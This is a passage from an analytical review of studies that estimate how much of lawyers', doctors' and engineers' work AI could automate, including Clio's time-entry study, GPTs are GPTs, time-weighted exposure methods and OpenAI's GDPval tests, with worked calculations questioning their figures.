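Clio first had a language model match the kinds of work in its software to O*NET's work activities. A language model then gave each activity an automation score from 0 to 100 percent, with a written justification that Clio used to refine the study. Clio identifies the scoring model as ChatGPT-4 on the methodology page, but as a model it hosts internally in the chapter. Finally, Clio sorted more than 7 million anonymised time entries from tens of thousands of lawyers into the same activities to measure each activity's share of the hourly work.

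In Clio's example, a firm can expect to bill only five hours for a task that usually takes ten and scores 50 percent. The score is therefore a prediction of time saved, which is a stronger claim than Goldman's classification of activities as open to automation or not.

The average scores for hourly work were 57 percent for lawyers, 69 percent for paralegals and 81 percent for administrative assistants. Clio also published part of the breakdown by activity.

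| Activity | Share of hourly work | Automation score |
|---|---|---|
| Documenting and recording information, getting information, analysing data or information | 66% | About 75% (implied by revenue figures) |
| Providing consultation and advice | 15% | 23% |
| Developing objectives and strategies | 1% | 20% |
| Everything else | 18% | Not published |

The 75 percent comes from Clio's estimate that AI puts $27,000 of revenue at risk for a lawyer who keeps billing by the hour. The three information activities earned at least $36,000 a year per lawyer. National Magazine's *AI use skyrocketing at North American law firms* also treats the $27,000 as part of the $36,000.

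### What the 74 percent is a share of

Clio has described the figure in several ways. In the report, it is variously a share of hourly billable tasks, hourly work and hourly revenue. Clio's press release, *AI-powered legal practices surge*, gives it as "up to 74%". A promotional page, Clio's *Everything You Need to Know About Artificial Intelligence in the Legal Industry*, applies it to all hourly work in the legal industry. Joshua Lenon, Clio's lawyer in residence and the study's main author, said in an interview for Marketplace's *AI use surges in law firms, report says* (2024) that AI could automate 74 percent of the time entries "to some degree".

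These versions can differ widely. If AI could save a tenth of the time on every entry, it could partly automate all of them but would save only 10 percent of the hours.

A chart in the report labels the 74 percent as the average for the entire industry. If that means an average over billed hours, lawyers can't be doing more than 29 percent of the billing, even if administrative assistants do all the rest:

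(0.29 × 57) + (0.71 × 81) = 74

Lawyers almost certainly bill far more than that. Clio lists average hourly rates in each state for lawyers, other staff and the whole firm. In California they are $391, $234 and $360. If the firm's rate is weighted by hours billed, lawyers there bill about 80 percent of the hours. The same calculation gives 86 percent in New York and 78 percent in Texas. With lawyers at 80 percent, the average score for all billed hours is 59 percent if paralegals bill the rest and 62 percent if administrative assistants do.

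The breakdown by activity also gives a total below 74. In percentage points, it is

(66 × 0.75) + (15 × 0.23) + (1 × 0.20) + (18 × r) = 53 + 18r

where r is the unpublished score for everything else. Even if AI could do all of that remaining work, the total would be 71 percent. If r is 40 percent, the total is 60.

So the 74 percent is very unlikely to be a share of all billed hours. Unless Clio publishes a formula that shows otherwise, my best guess is that it's the average score within the three information activities, because 74 percent of $36,000 is $26,640, which rounds to Clio's $27,000. Lenon's version fits less well because even advice scores 23 percent, so nearly every entry would count as automatable to some degree unless Clio used a cut-off that it doesn't mention.

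Alternatively, Clio may have calculated the $27,000 by applying its headline figure of 74 percent to the $36,000. In that case, the score for the three activities is unknown, and only the comparison by role is evidence against the 74 percent. Under either explanation, the lawyers' figure of 57 percent is the one to compare with other estimates.

### Why the invoices gave 13 percent

Remus and Levy also started from billing records but estimated 13 percent. Their invoices came from firms that work for companies, while Clio's customers include many solo lawyers and small firms. Clio's overall figure also includes support staff, whose work scored higher than lawyers'.

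The two studies also sorted the hours differently. In the invoices, the largest firms billed 28.5 percent of their time to "analysis and strategy". Clio put 1 percent under developing objectives and strategies, and two thirds under its three broad information activities. An hour spent reading a contract and deciding whether to sue over it could go under either heading, and Clio's study would score it at about 75 percent as an information activity but about 20 percent as strategy.

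The table below applies each study's assumed savings to the other study's hours to show how much these differences matter. For Clio's entries, Remus and Levy's savings are 19 percent on the three information activities and 5 percent on everything else. For the invoices, Clio's scores are 75 percent on tasks that are largely reading and writing and 23 percent (its score for advice) on everything else. The lower right figure uses the same two scores.

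| Hours | Remus and Levy's savings | Clio's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Largest firms' invoices, 2012 to early 2015 | 14% | 52% |
| Clio's time entries | 14% | 57% |

Changing the hours moves the result by at most 5 points, compared with about 40 for changing the savings. Nearly all of the gap between the two estimates therefore comes from what each study assumed about the software.

Part of that gap comes from real progress in the software, but it is hard to say how much, because neither study measured the time software saves lawyers.

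### Real hours, untested scores

The time entries are the best part of the study. Lawyers recorded them to bill clients, so the weights reflect actual work. The entries also cover small firms that were missing from the earlier invoices.

The entries cover only billed time, however. Clio reports that lawyers bill an average of 37 percent of an eight-hour day, or just under three hours. Saving 57 percent of those hours would free about 1.7 hours, or 21 percent of the day. AI may also save time on unbilled work, which the estimate doesn't include.

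The scores are much weaker evidence. Clio doesn't report checking them against lawyers' judgements or against the time that any task takes with and without AI. Agreement between several AI raters would not show that the scores are accurate, because the raters could all score the same tasks too high.

Each score also covers different kinds of work. "Getting information" could mean searching case law or interviewing a nervous client. Clio supports its high score for this activity by noting that developers train generative AI on vast amounts of data, but that has little to do with whether a model can find out the facts of a case. Its example of analysing information is a study of every decision by a particular judge, to help a lawyer assess which arguments might work. Few small firms would have billed a client for that before AI, so it looks more like a new service than time saved on existing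 work.

Clio also makes no separate allowance for checking time. Lenon told Marketplace that lawyers have to double-check what AI produces, and gave the example of a Connecticut lawyer who asks ChatGPT for a document and gets legal language from New York and California. If checking reduced the saving on the three information activities from 75 to 55 percent, the 57 percent in the table above would drop to 44 percent.

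Clio has a commercial interest in a high estimate because it sells AI tools to law firms, and it recommends one of them, Clio Duo, in the same chapter. Lenon said the result "was so much higher than I was anticipating", according to Legal Tech Monitor (2024). His surprise is some evidence that Clio didn't set out to produce a high estimate, but it doesn't make the scores more accurate. Legal Tech Monitor found a study of so many time entries hard to dispute. The 7 million entries do support the figures for hours, but they don't improve the scores, because a model assigned those only once per activity.

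Lenon doesn't expect firms to need fewer lawyers. He argues that lawyers miss much potential work, partly because they fail to answer calls and e-mails, and points out that the number of cases per timekeeper has grown by 26 percent since 2016. The growth needed to offset Clio's estimate is much larger. If AI saved 57 percent of lawyers' hours on each case, the volume of work would have to rise by 133 percent to keep total hours level, and if it saved 74 percent, by 285 percent. Legal Tech Monitor doubts that there would be enough new work, and expects many firms to put off automation as long as hourly billing pays well.

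### Hours and revenue since 2024

Clio has not published a new estimate. Its *2025 Legal Trends Report* (2025) repeats that AI could automate as much as 74 percent of billable work and cites the 2024 report.

Clio's customers have been billing more hours. Clio's *2026 Legal Trends Report* (2026) found that the average lawyer recorded 28 percent of the day as billable in 2016 and 39 percent in 2025, and it projects 42 percent, or about 3.4 hours, for 2026. Most of the rise came before law firms widely used AI. Lawyers may be taking on more cases or spending less of the day on administration. They may also be recording their time more completely, which Clio's AI helps them do.

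The revenue loss Clio warned of in 2024 has not appeared either. Clio based its $27,000 figure partly on guidance from the American Bar Association that lawyers who bill by the hour may charge only for the time they spend. By 2026, firms using Clio's AI were earning 8.1 percent more per responsible lawyer (the lawyer in charge of a case) than comparable firms without it. Clio puts the difference at about $1,800 a month, or $21,600 a year. It also found that 64 percent of legal professionals at firms using AI reported a positive effect on revenue, up from 36 percent a year earlier.

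The comparison between firms probably overstates what AI contributed, because firms chose whether to use it and successful firms may buy more software anyway. Clio had already found that firms with fast-growing revenue used its AI twice as much as others. The gains also look less common among the small firms that make up much of Clio's market. According to Clio's *Small Law Firms Lag Larger Peers on Using AI to Grow Revenue*, fewer than 33 percent of solo and small firms had increased revenue with AI.

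One reason may be a shortage of clients. A solo family lawyer in Minnesota told Clio that she was spending much less time on each case and could take on ten times the work, but didn't have the clients and so had less to do. In her case, AI has reduced the total amount of work as well as the time each case takes.

Clio expected AI to push firms towards flat fees. In the UK and Ireland, flat or fixed fees now cover 53 percent of cases and hourly billing 32 percent, according to Clio's *Legal AI Use Is Widespread in UK&I, But Integration Challenges Remain* (2026). Among smaller American firms, however, those billing only by the hour outnumber those billing only flat fees by nearly 5 to 1, and flat fees became less common over the past year, according to Ambrogi's *Reports of the Billable Hour’s Demise Are Greatly Exaggerated, 8am Data Finds* (2026).

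## Rating tasks one by one, and weighting them by time

Before Clio, *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) had already used a language model, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4, to rate people's work. Most current exposure figures use or adapt the paper's method. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI.

Raters took one task or activity from O*NET at a time and asked whether a language model could at least halve the time it takes, at equal quality. They chose between three labels:

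- No exposure: a model would not halve the time, or would make the result worse. Tasks that need a lot of contact with people also belong here.
- Direct exposure: a chat program such as ChatGPT could halve the time by itself.
- Exposure with added software: a chat program alone could not, but software built on top of it could, for instance by searching a firm's documents or reading images.

The instructions described a model that could take in about 2,000 words and had no information about the past year. Tasks involving a long contract or a recent judgment therefore fell into the group that needed added software. The instructions' example ratings put negotiating contracts in this group. They also included prescribing medication as an allergist, on the grounds that a model can suggest diagnoses and write the prescription but a person still has to decide. The instructions also assumed that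 AI could not read exact measurements from an image, which would have ruled out much of the work engineers do with drawings.

The human raters were the researchers themselves and contractors who had reviewed OpenAI's models. They rated O*NET's 2,087 shared activities and some of the individual tasks, mostly without knowing which occupation an activity came from. The occupation can matter a great deal. For example, "Execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both a casino cashier who cashes a cheque in person and an online merchant who confirms orders by e-mail. GPT-4 rated all 19,265 tasks and was given the occupation for each one. Eloundou and colleagues concede that good ratings need people who do the job or know it well.

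### Three scores for each occupation

The ratings produce three scores. If D is the share of an occupation's tasks with direct exposure and S is the share with exposure through added software, then

α = D

β = D + ½S

ζ = D + S

An occupation with 20 tasks, 4 of them directly exposed and 8 that need added software, scores 20 percent on α, 40 percent on β and 60 percent on ζ. Across all O*NET tasks, the human ratings averaged 15, 31 and 47 percent on the same three measures, and GPT-4's averaged 14, 35 and 56 percent.

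The paper prints no scores for lawyers, doctors or engineers, only averages for broad groups that include them.

| Group | Includes | α (people / GPT-4) | β (people / GPT-4) | ζ (people / GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations needing the most preparation | Lawyers | 23% / 13% | 43% / 45% | 63% / 76% |
| Occupations needing an internship or residency | Doctors | 16% / 6% | 36% / 38% | 55% / 71% |
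| Occupations needing a bachelor's degree | Most engineers | 23% / 17% | 47% / 51% | 70% / 84% |

These group scores are poor substitutes for scores of the professions themselves. Lawyers share their group with pharmacists and astronomers, and the bachelor's group covers about 72 million workers. The results also depend heavily on the choice of score. In the table, the same raters' figure for the lawyers' group rises from 23 percent to 63 percent when added software counts.

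ζ is the better guide for 2026. Ordinary AI products can now search the web, read long files and interpret images, so they include much of what required added software in 2023. The raters were also judging how well 2023 models could reason. They gave lower scores to occupations that depend on science and critical thinking than to those that depend on writing and programming. Current models are far better at scientific reasoning, so the scores for scientific work are probably too low now.

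The people and GPT-4 appear to agree well. They gave matching answers on direct exposure 81 percent of the time. But each rated only about 15 percent of tasks as directly exposed, so two raters who assigned the label at random, at those rates, would agree on

(0.15 × 0.14) + (0.85 × 0.86) = 0.75

or 75 percent of tasks. The correlation between their ratings was only 0.22. On ζ they agreed 82 percent of the time, where chance would give about 50 percent, and the correlation was 0.65. So the raters mostly agreed about whether AI could help with a task, but not about whether it needed extra software to do so.

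They tended to disagree about tasks where several people would have to change their habits, such as meetings and negotiations, and tasks where a rule or custom calls for human judgement or empathy, such as counselling. Both kinds are common in law and medicine.

### From shares of tasks to shares of hours

Eloundou and colleagues either counted all tasks equally or gave core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones. They noticed that ignoring the importance of tasks produced some odd results, such as a fairly high score for barbers. But Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that the distinction between core and supplemental tasks explains only 1.3 percent of the variation in their estimates of how long tasks take. Ratings of importance, which Goldman used, predicted time better, but the rankings of tasks by importance and by time had a statistically significant correlation in only 504 of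 876 occupations.

Their own estimates, published in August 2026, start from a simple identity:

time share of a task = (times a day) × (hours each time) ÷ 7

The 7 is the number of hours a day that people spend on tasks listed in O*NET. The other hour of a standard eight-hour day goes to breaks and unlisted work.

The number of times a day workers do each task comes from O*NET's survey. "Hourly or more" counts as 7 times a day, "several times daily" as 2 and "daily" as 1. Rarer tasks count as fractions, which the researchers calculated from official data on the hours and weeks worked in each occupation.

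The survey doesn't cover how long a task takes each time. The researchers first asked a language model for the hours, but its answers, combined with the frequencies, added up to more hours than people work. So for every pair of tasks in an occupation, they asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 the easier question of which one takes a typical worker longer to do once, without AI. The model could also answer that the two were about the same or that it couldn't tell. The researchers discarded those answers, along with any that the model gave with a probability below 70 percent, and ranked the tasks by how many times each was judged to take longer. The comparisons cost $250 for all 876 occupations.

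A linear program then turned each ranking into hours. A linear program finds the values that make some quantity as large as possible while obeying a set of limits. Here the limits were that the day adds up to 7 hours and that each task takes longer than the next one down the ranking by at least a fixed margin. Among the solutions that obey the limits, the program picks the one with the largest gap between the longest task and the shortest. In symbols, with f for times a day and w for hours each time:

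maximise w(longest) − w(shortest)

subject to Σ f × w = 7, w(higher-ranked) ≥ w(next) + margin, and every w ≥ 0

The table shows the solution for an invented professional with four tasks and a margin of one hour.

| Task, from longest to shortest | Times a day | Hours each time | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting reports | 0.5 | 6 | 3 |
| Meeting clients | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Updating records | 2 | 1 | 2 |
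| Answering messages | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 7 |

If AI could do the drafting and the records, it could do half of the tasks, but those tasks take up 5 of the 7 hours, or 71 percent of the time.

The program as published always gives the shortest task no time, as it does with messages in the example, because any time given to that task narrows the gap the program is designed to widen. The frequencies also undercount very frequent tasks, since someone who answers fifty messages a day still counts as doing it seven times. The method therefore probably gives short, frequent tasks too little weight.

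It may also understate the time spent on very long tasks. For a task that runs over several sessions, such as writing a book, the instructions to GPT-5.2 define one instance as a day's progress. But lawyers who report writing a brief once a month may mean a whole brief, which can take a week.

In 64 percent of occupations, no set of hours satisfied every limit, so the researchers dropped parts of the ranking, starting with the shortest tasks, until a solution existed. The limits left little room for other solutions. The most different one the researchers found was 1.5 hours away from the published solution in an average occupation, and 6 hours away in the worst. Changing the program's goal to spreading time as evenly as the limits allow made little difference to the overall results.

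### Checks with lawyers and software developers

The workers who checked the rankings came from the survey site Prolific and compared pairs of tasks from their own jobs. Of the 16 people who said they were lawyers, ten passed the attention and comprehension tests. The lawyers' combined ranking had a Kendall's tau correlation of 0.58 with the program's, which means that, if there are no ties, the two rankings put 79 percent of pairs in the same order. The correlation for software developers was 0.57. The study did not test doctors or any other engineers.

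A typical lawyer's own ranking matched the combined ranking somewhat better, at 0.67, but this comparison favours the lawyers because each of them contributed to the combined ranking. So the program's ranking is about as good as one working lawyer's, or a little worse.

The check covers only the order of the tasks. Two sets of estimates can rank tasks identically even if drafting takes twice as long as a phone call in one and twenty times as long in the other. Law firms' time records could test the hours, but the study does not use them. Its time shares correlate moderately, at 0.55, with an earlier set from researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. That earlier set came from asking a language model directly, so the agreement is not independent evidence.

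### What changes when tasks count by time

Weighting tasks by time lowers the exposure of most occupations but raises it for the most exposed, as the massage therapists and actuaries described earlier show. The exposure of forest and conservation workers also falls, from 29 to about 4 percent, because they spend most of their time running machinery and cutting trees, and little on exposed tasks such as keeping tallies.

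Eleven of the 25 most exposed occupations drop off the list when tasks are weighted by time, and nine of those are clerical or customer service jobs. Much of their exposed work is quick transactions, such as updating a record. Part of this shift may come from how the method treats short tasks. Most of the occupations that replace the eleven are analytical.

| Occupation | Share of tasks exposed | Share of time exposed |
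|---|---|---|
| Judicial law clerks | 39% | 91% |
| Computer programmers | 70% | 91% |
| Web developers | 84% | 98% |
| Software testers | 81% | 91% |
| Information security engineers | 75% | 82% |

Judicial law clerks are the closest to lawyers. They research the law and draft opinions for judges, and those few tasks take up most of their day. A practising lawyer also negotiates, advises clients and sometimes appears in court, so the clerks' 91 percent is more relevant to a junior lawyer who only researches and drafts than to the profession as a whole.

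Lawyers, doctors, and civil, mechanical and electrical engineers are not among the 25 most exposed occupations by time. The last occupation on the list has 87 percent of its time exposed, so the figure for lawyers, whom the study covered, can be no higher. That limit is loose, but it rules out nearly all of a lawyer's time being exposed, as a web developer's is.

All of these percentages also depend on the ratings of which tasks are exposed. Better time shares don't correct a wrong rating, and they make the error bigger if the wrongly rated task takes a lot of time.

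### How far AI raters disagree

In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026) tested how much the ratings depend on which language model supplies them. They had nine models from three companies rate 44 work activities in each of 25 British occupational groups, using the same instructions. The models estimated the probability of each level of exposure, which in this study meant saving at least 25 percent of the time. The researchers then scored jobs from 0 to 1, using workers' reports of how important each activity was in their jobs.

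The share of British jobs that scored above 0.5 ranged from less than 0.1 percent under one model to 38 percent under another. This makes the disagreement look larger than it is, because the average score varied much less, from 0.29 to 0.46. Moderately higher scores can push many jobs past a fixed cutoff. Published figures often use such a cutoff, including the well-known estimate by Eloundou and colleagues that 19 percent of American workers have at least half of their tasks exposed.

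The models agreed much more closely on rankings, with a correlation of between 0.74 and 0.92 for any two models. Information technology professionals, for example, ranked second out of 78 occupations on average, and no model put them lower than twelfth. All nine models ranked physical strength and stamina as the two least exposed activities, while reading and writing long documents were near the top.

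Changing the definition of exposure had a similar effect to changing the model. When Henseke and colleagues raised the required time saving from 25 to 50 percent, the share of jobs above 0.5 fell from 29 to 4 percent, but the order of the jobs hardly changed. The ranking of professions by exposure is therefore more reliable than the percentage given for any one of them.

Rerunning the same model is a weak test because it gives almost the same ranking each time. Reliability across repeated runs was 0.96 for one of Google's models and 0.89 for one of OpenAI's. It fell to 0.75 between different versions of Google's models, about the same as between models from different companies. Averaging all nine models raised it to 0.96.

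Averaging can't remove an error that all the models share. The models have probably all learned from the same public discussion of which jobs AI will affect, and may partly be repeating it. Henseke and colleagues say their method cannot detect this. The ratings did help predict which workers reported using AI, which suggests they contain real information, but workers may have picked up the same ideas as the models about what counts as AI.

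### Simulating a task step by step

A single rating for a whole task can hide the steps that AI can't do. To try to reveal those steps, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, had a language model play a worker, break each task into steps, estimate how long each step takes, and then estimate how much of that time a current chatbot would save. They added up the savings from each step to get the saving for the task. They ran the simulation three times per task and used the middle result.

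One of their examples is a restaurant host who takes reservations. The estimated time saved was 80 to 100 percent with a conventional rating, but 0 to 25 percent in the simulation. One step is to update the waiting list and call guests when a table is free. A chatbot can write the message, but that saves very little time unless the restaurant connects the chatbot to the system that holds the list and sends the messages.

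In the simulation, AI could save at least a quarter of the time on at least half of the tasks in 46.6 percent of the 857 occupations. With conventional ratings and updated instructions, the share was 68.7 percent. The most common obstacle was physical work. Others included live interaction, real-time monitoring, privacy, and systems the chatbot could not access.

Unlike physical work, privacy and closed systems are obstacles that an employer can largely remove by giving an AI system secure access, without any improvement in the AI. Lawyers hold confidential client files, hospitals keep patient records in their own software, and engineering firms have design models that outsiders can't open. The simulation assumes an ordinary chatbot, so its estimate is probably too low for a firm that has already given an AI system this access.

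The steps make the estimates easier to check. For example, in the simulation, AI could help architects who administer construction contracts by summarising clauses, comparing payment schedules with evidence from inspections, and writing up notes after calls with contractors. An architect could read that list and point out what is missing. The times are still a language model's guesses, though, and Wan and colleagues did not time any workers.

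### Seven models and the government's categories

Studies that use different methods disagree even more. Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, compared seven models of exposure. Two were Frey and Osborne's probabilities and the ratings from *GPTs are GPTs*. For three others, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2018) surveyed people about which activities suit machine learning, Webb (2020) looked for O*NET tasks in the titles of AI patents, and Felten and colleagues (2021) asked people which human abilities ten AI applications could serve. Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic combined task ratings with records of how people used Claude in August and November 2025. Steele and Cruz built the seventh model themselves from records of Claude and ChatGPT use.

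| Model | What the score measures | Average occupation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Probability that the whole job can be automated | 0.50 | 0.003 to 0.99 |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Suitability for machine learning, from 1 to 5 | 3.46 | 2.83 to 3.91 |
| Webb | Percentage of phrases from AI patents found in the job's tasks | 0.42 | 0 to 1.49 |
| Felten and colleagues | Distance from the average occupation, in standard deviations | 0.04 | −2.67 to 1.53 |
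| Eloundou and colleagues | Share of the job that a language model could fully automate | 0.32 | 0 to 0.84 |
| Massenkoff and McCrory | Share of suitable tasks that Claude is handling | 0.08 | 0 to 0.73 |
| Steele and Cruz | Percentage of tasks that AI could feasibly automate | 23.6 | 15.8 to 49.8 |

Only some of these scores are shares, and none is a share of hours saved. The entry for Eloundou and colleagues is their score for full automation, which is separate from α, β and ζ.

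The models also rest on different assumptions about professional work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treated high-stakes tasks as less suitable for machines, which lowers the scores of jobs that involve them. The later models don't make this adjustment. Webb used patents, which over-represent inventions that involve hardware. Steele and Cruz assumed that AI could do 80 percent of the tasks that appear most often in Claude's records and 5 percent of those that never appear, which make up 85 percent of all tasks. Their average depends on these two assumptions.

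They responded to the disagreement by averaging five of the models. On that average, jobs in healthcare practice offered the best combination of high pay and low exposure, which fits with Goldman's lower figure for healthcare. An average ranking like this is useful for someone choosing a career, but it can't show how many hours AI would save, because the models it combines don't measure hours.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the country's official employment forecasts, used Felten and colleagues' scores to identify the occupations that generative AI was most likely to affect, and later updated them with scores from *GPTs are GPTs*, according to a bureau presentation. In August 2026 the bureau introduced its own exposure categories in *Employment Projections* (2026). They compare occupations by what AI could do in them and how much people already use it, but don't measure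 how many hours it could save. According to TechInformed, the bureau warns that the categories don't separate automation from assistance and are not forecasts of employment or of workers replaced.

The bureau's forecasts, published on the same day, show why the warning is needed. It expects total US employment to grow by 3.5 percent between 2025 and 2035. Employment is expected to grow by 8.6 percent in professional, scientific and technical services, which include law firms and engineering consultancies, and by 9.5 percent in private healthcare and social assistance. The forecast is 7 percent for computer and mathematical occupations, which are highly exposed by most measures.

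The forecasts are only weak evidence that AI will not replace professionals' hours, because they start from past trends and the Bureau of Labor Statistics adjusts them for new technology only where it sees convincing evidence. If AI changes professional work faster than earlier technologies did, the forecasts will be slow to reflect it.

### What a perfect rating would leave out

Even if raters judged every task correctly, their figures would leave out the harm that mistakes cause. *GPTs are GPTs* defines work as equal in quality if the person who receives it would not notice or care that AI had helped. But a client may not notice a missing precedent until the case is lost, or a wrong load in a calculation until a beam cracks.

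A rare mistake can outweigh the time saved. Suppose AI saves an engineer two hours on a calculation, worth $400, but raises the chance of an undetected error that costs $1 million from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The expected cost of the extra errors is

(0.001 − 0.0001) × $1,000,000 = $900

so the firm loses $500 on average each time it uses AI, although the task is rated as exposed. The same sum works in AI's favour if it makes fewer mistakes than the engineer. In that case it could be worth using even on tasks where it saves no time at all.

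Ratings also take little account of who is responsible for a decision. The allergist's prescription counts as exposed even though the doctor must still make the decision. How long that takes depends on how far the doctor trusts the AI's suggestion and on who is liable if it is wrong. Eloundou and colleagues make the same point about law, where a model's usefulness depends on whether lawyers can rely on its output without checking the original documents. They thought the need for human oversight was especially hard to predict for tasks that models do as well as people or better.

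The list of tasks may also be incomplete. Eloundou and colleagues doubt that every occupation can be fully divided into tasks, and say a list may miss skills that people use without naming them. Tasks can also depend on one another, so a quick draft saves no time if the next step has to wait for a client's decision.

The work missing from a task list can take up much of the week. Henseke and colleagues estimate that the 44 activities in their British survey account for only about a third of working hours. Their scores predicted workers' use of AI best when the researchers assumed that the remaining hours were like the listed ones, and much less well when they assumed that AI could help with all of the remaining hours. O*NET's lists are more specific to each job, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues assume in calculating time shares that the lists cover 7 hours of an 8-hour day. If 60 percent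 of those 7 hours is exposed, the exposed share of the whole day is between 52.5 and 65 percent, depending on how much of the missing hour is exposed. If the list covers only 5 hours, the range is 37.5 to 75 percent. Lists drawn up before AI came into use also leave out work that AI creates, such as checking its drafts.

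## Blind tests of finished professional work

Ratings of tasks are predictions about what a model could do. A more direct method is to give a model the work and ask people in the profession to judge the result. The best-known test of this kind, OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, each with a professional's finished work to compare with the model's.

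### How OpenAI built GDPval

OpenAI chose nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US output. From each sector it took up to five mainly digital occupations with the highest total pay. An occupation counted as mainly digital if a language model classified at least 60 percent of its O*NET tasks as digital, weighted by importance, relevance and frequency.

The list includes lawyers, software developers, mechanical engineers, industrial engineers, registered nurses, nurse practitioners and pharmacists, but no doctors, civil engineers or electrical engineers. Patwardhan and colleagues don't explain why doctors are missing. Official statistics split doctors into specialties such as cardiology, which makes each group's total pay smaller, and much of doctors' work is not digital.

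The task writers had an average of 14 years' experience and drew on work they had done. Each task has a request, usually with reference files, and a deliverable such as a report, spreadsheet, slide deck or design file. An average of five reviewers checked each task. The typical expert needs about seven hours to do a task by hand.

For the main comparison, OpenAI used 220 of the tasks, five for each occupation. Experts in the same occupation read the request and the files, then ranked the deliverables without knowing which came from a person. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The blinding was imperfect because Claude often wrote in the first person and xAI's model Grok occasionally mentioned its name. Two experts who judged the same deliverable agreed 71 percent of the time, counting cases where only one of them saw a tie as half an agreement.

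### From 48 percent to 85 percent

In the first results, experts judged 47.6 percent of Claude Opus 4.1's deliverables to be as good as the human's or better, the highest share of any model tested. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 39.0 percent and its older GPT-4o scored 12.5 percent. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 had reached 80.3 percent, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026).

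OpenAI then stopped reporting comparisons with people. Its July launch announcement, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), instead gives ratings from GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval that compares models with one another. GPT-5.6 Sol has 1,748 points and GPT-5.5 has 1,494. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which a 254-point gap normally means that the stronger side wins about 81 percent of the time. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for the later GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes. Current models would probably score above 85 percent against professionals, but it is hard to say how far above without a new comparison.

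Neither 2026 announcement breaks the scores down by profession. The 2025 paper charts scores by occupation, but each occupation has only five tasks, so a different outcome on one task changes the occupation's score by 20 points. That is too coarse to tell whether models do better at law than at mechanical engineering.

A win also partly reflects presentation. Claude Opus 4.1 scored higher overall than GPT-5. Claude did especially well on layout and formatting, while GPT-5 did especially well on following instructions and calculating correctly. That ranking may be right for slide decks, but an engineer choosing between two load calculations would want the correct one, regardless of formatting.

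The 220 tasks cover 208 of the 1,470 O*NET tasks for these occupations, or 14 percent, and OpenAI selected them from work that people do on a computer, so the 85 percent figure does not measure a share of anyone's job.

Some evidence suggests that GDPval scores relate to how people use the models. OpenAI researchers compared 19 types of business department and found that use of the company's most capable models tended to grow faster where GPT-5.6 had improved more on GDPval. The correlation was 0.34, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). With only 19 departments, a correlation at least that strong would occur by chance alone about 15 percent of the time.

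### Try, check and redo

A professional who hands a task to a model has to check the result and do the job by hand if it isn't good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the total time as

expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the model's running time, R is the time an expert takes to review the deliverable, w is the chance that it is good enough, and H is the time the task takes by hand. For w they use the model's win rate against the human professional.

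Across the 220 tasks, H averaged 404 minutes and R averaged 109. GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes for a task, roughly a ninetieth of the human time. With its win rate of 39 percent, the formula gives

4.5 + 109 + (0.61 × 404) = 360 minutes

So a model that works 90 times faster than a person saves 11 percent of the person's time. With GPT-4o the total is 464 minutes, which is longer than the person would take without the model. The approach saves time only if w is greater than (M + R) ÷ H, which is 28 percent with GPT-5's figures.

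M leaves out the time a person spends writing the request and collecting the files. For an office, a more useful version is

expected time = prompting + checking + (1 − success rate) × time by hand

The table applies it to a seven-hour task that takes 15 minutes to hand over.

| Success rate | Checking | Expected time | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 hour | 0.25 + 1 + 3.5 = 4.75 hours | 32% |
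| 90% | 1 hour | 0.25 + 1 + 0.7 = 1.95 hours | 72% |
| 50% | 3 hours | 0.25 + 3 + 3.5 = 6.75 hours | 4% |
| 90% | 3 hours | 0.25 + 3 + 0.7 = 3.95 hours | 44% |

The last column is the net fraction of time saved per case, the final term in the identity for hours saved.

Putting GPT-5.5's 84.9 percent into OpenAI's formula, with the other figures unchanged, gives a total of about 175 minutes, a time saving of 57 percent. The expert spends 109 of those minutes checking the output, so even a model that never failed would save only 72 percent. Halving the checking time would save nearly as much time as making the model perfect.

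These results depend heavily on treating every loss as a failure. OpenAI asked other experts to review the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to a human's. They rated about half as acceptable but weaker than the human's, preferred the model's in 23 percent of cases, and considered 29 percent unfit for use. Since GPT-5 lost about 61 percent of its comparisons, roughly 18 percent of all its deliverables were unfit. If the professional redoes only those, GPT-5's saving rises from 11 to 54 percent.

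Other assumptions make the formula too optimistic. The graders bore no responsibility for the work, so they may have checked it less carefully than a professional who has to sign it. The formula also assumes that the reviewer always recognises a bad deliverable. It estimates the time saved by combining separate averages, whereas trials with practising lawyers have timed the work directly.

### Sixty thousand judgements by workers

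*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study by MIT researchers, covered many more tasks than GDPval, in less detail. It collected more than 60,000 judgements of answers from 41 language models on 6,648 O*NET tasks.

A language model removed tasks on which AI seemed likely to cut the time needed by less than 10 percent. The researchers then wrote up to two concrete examples of each remaining task, and five models answered each example in no more than 700 words. People with experience of the job scored the answers from 1 to 9, based on how they thought a manager would receive them. A score of 7 meant the answer was just good enough to use without edits, 8 meant it was as good as an average worker's, and 9 meant it was better than an average worker's.

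Across all models, 60 percent of answers scored at least 7, 49.7 percent scored at least 8, and 27 percent scored 9. The results for engineering, law and medicine come from O*NET's broad job families.

| Job family | Usable without edits | Average time by hand | Answers scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 hours | 600 |
| Architecture and engineering | 55.1% | 21.3 hours | 2,725 |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 20.2 hours | 5,755 |
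| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 64.9% | 3.8 hours | 5,235 |

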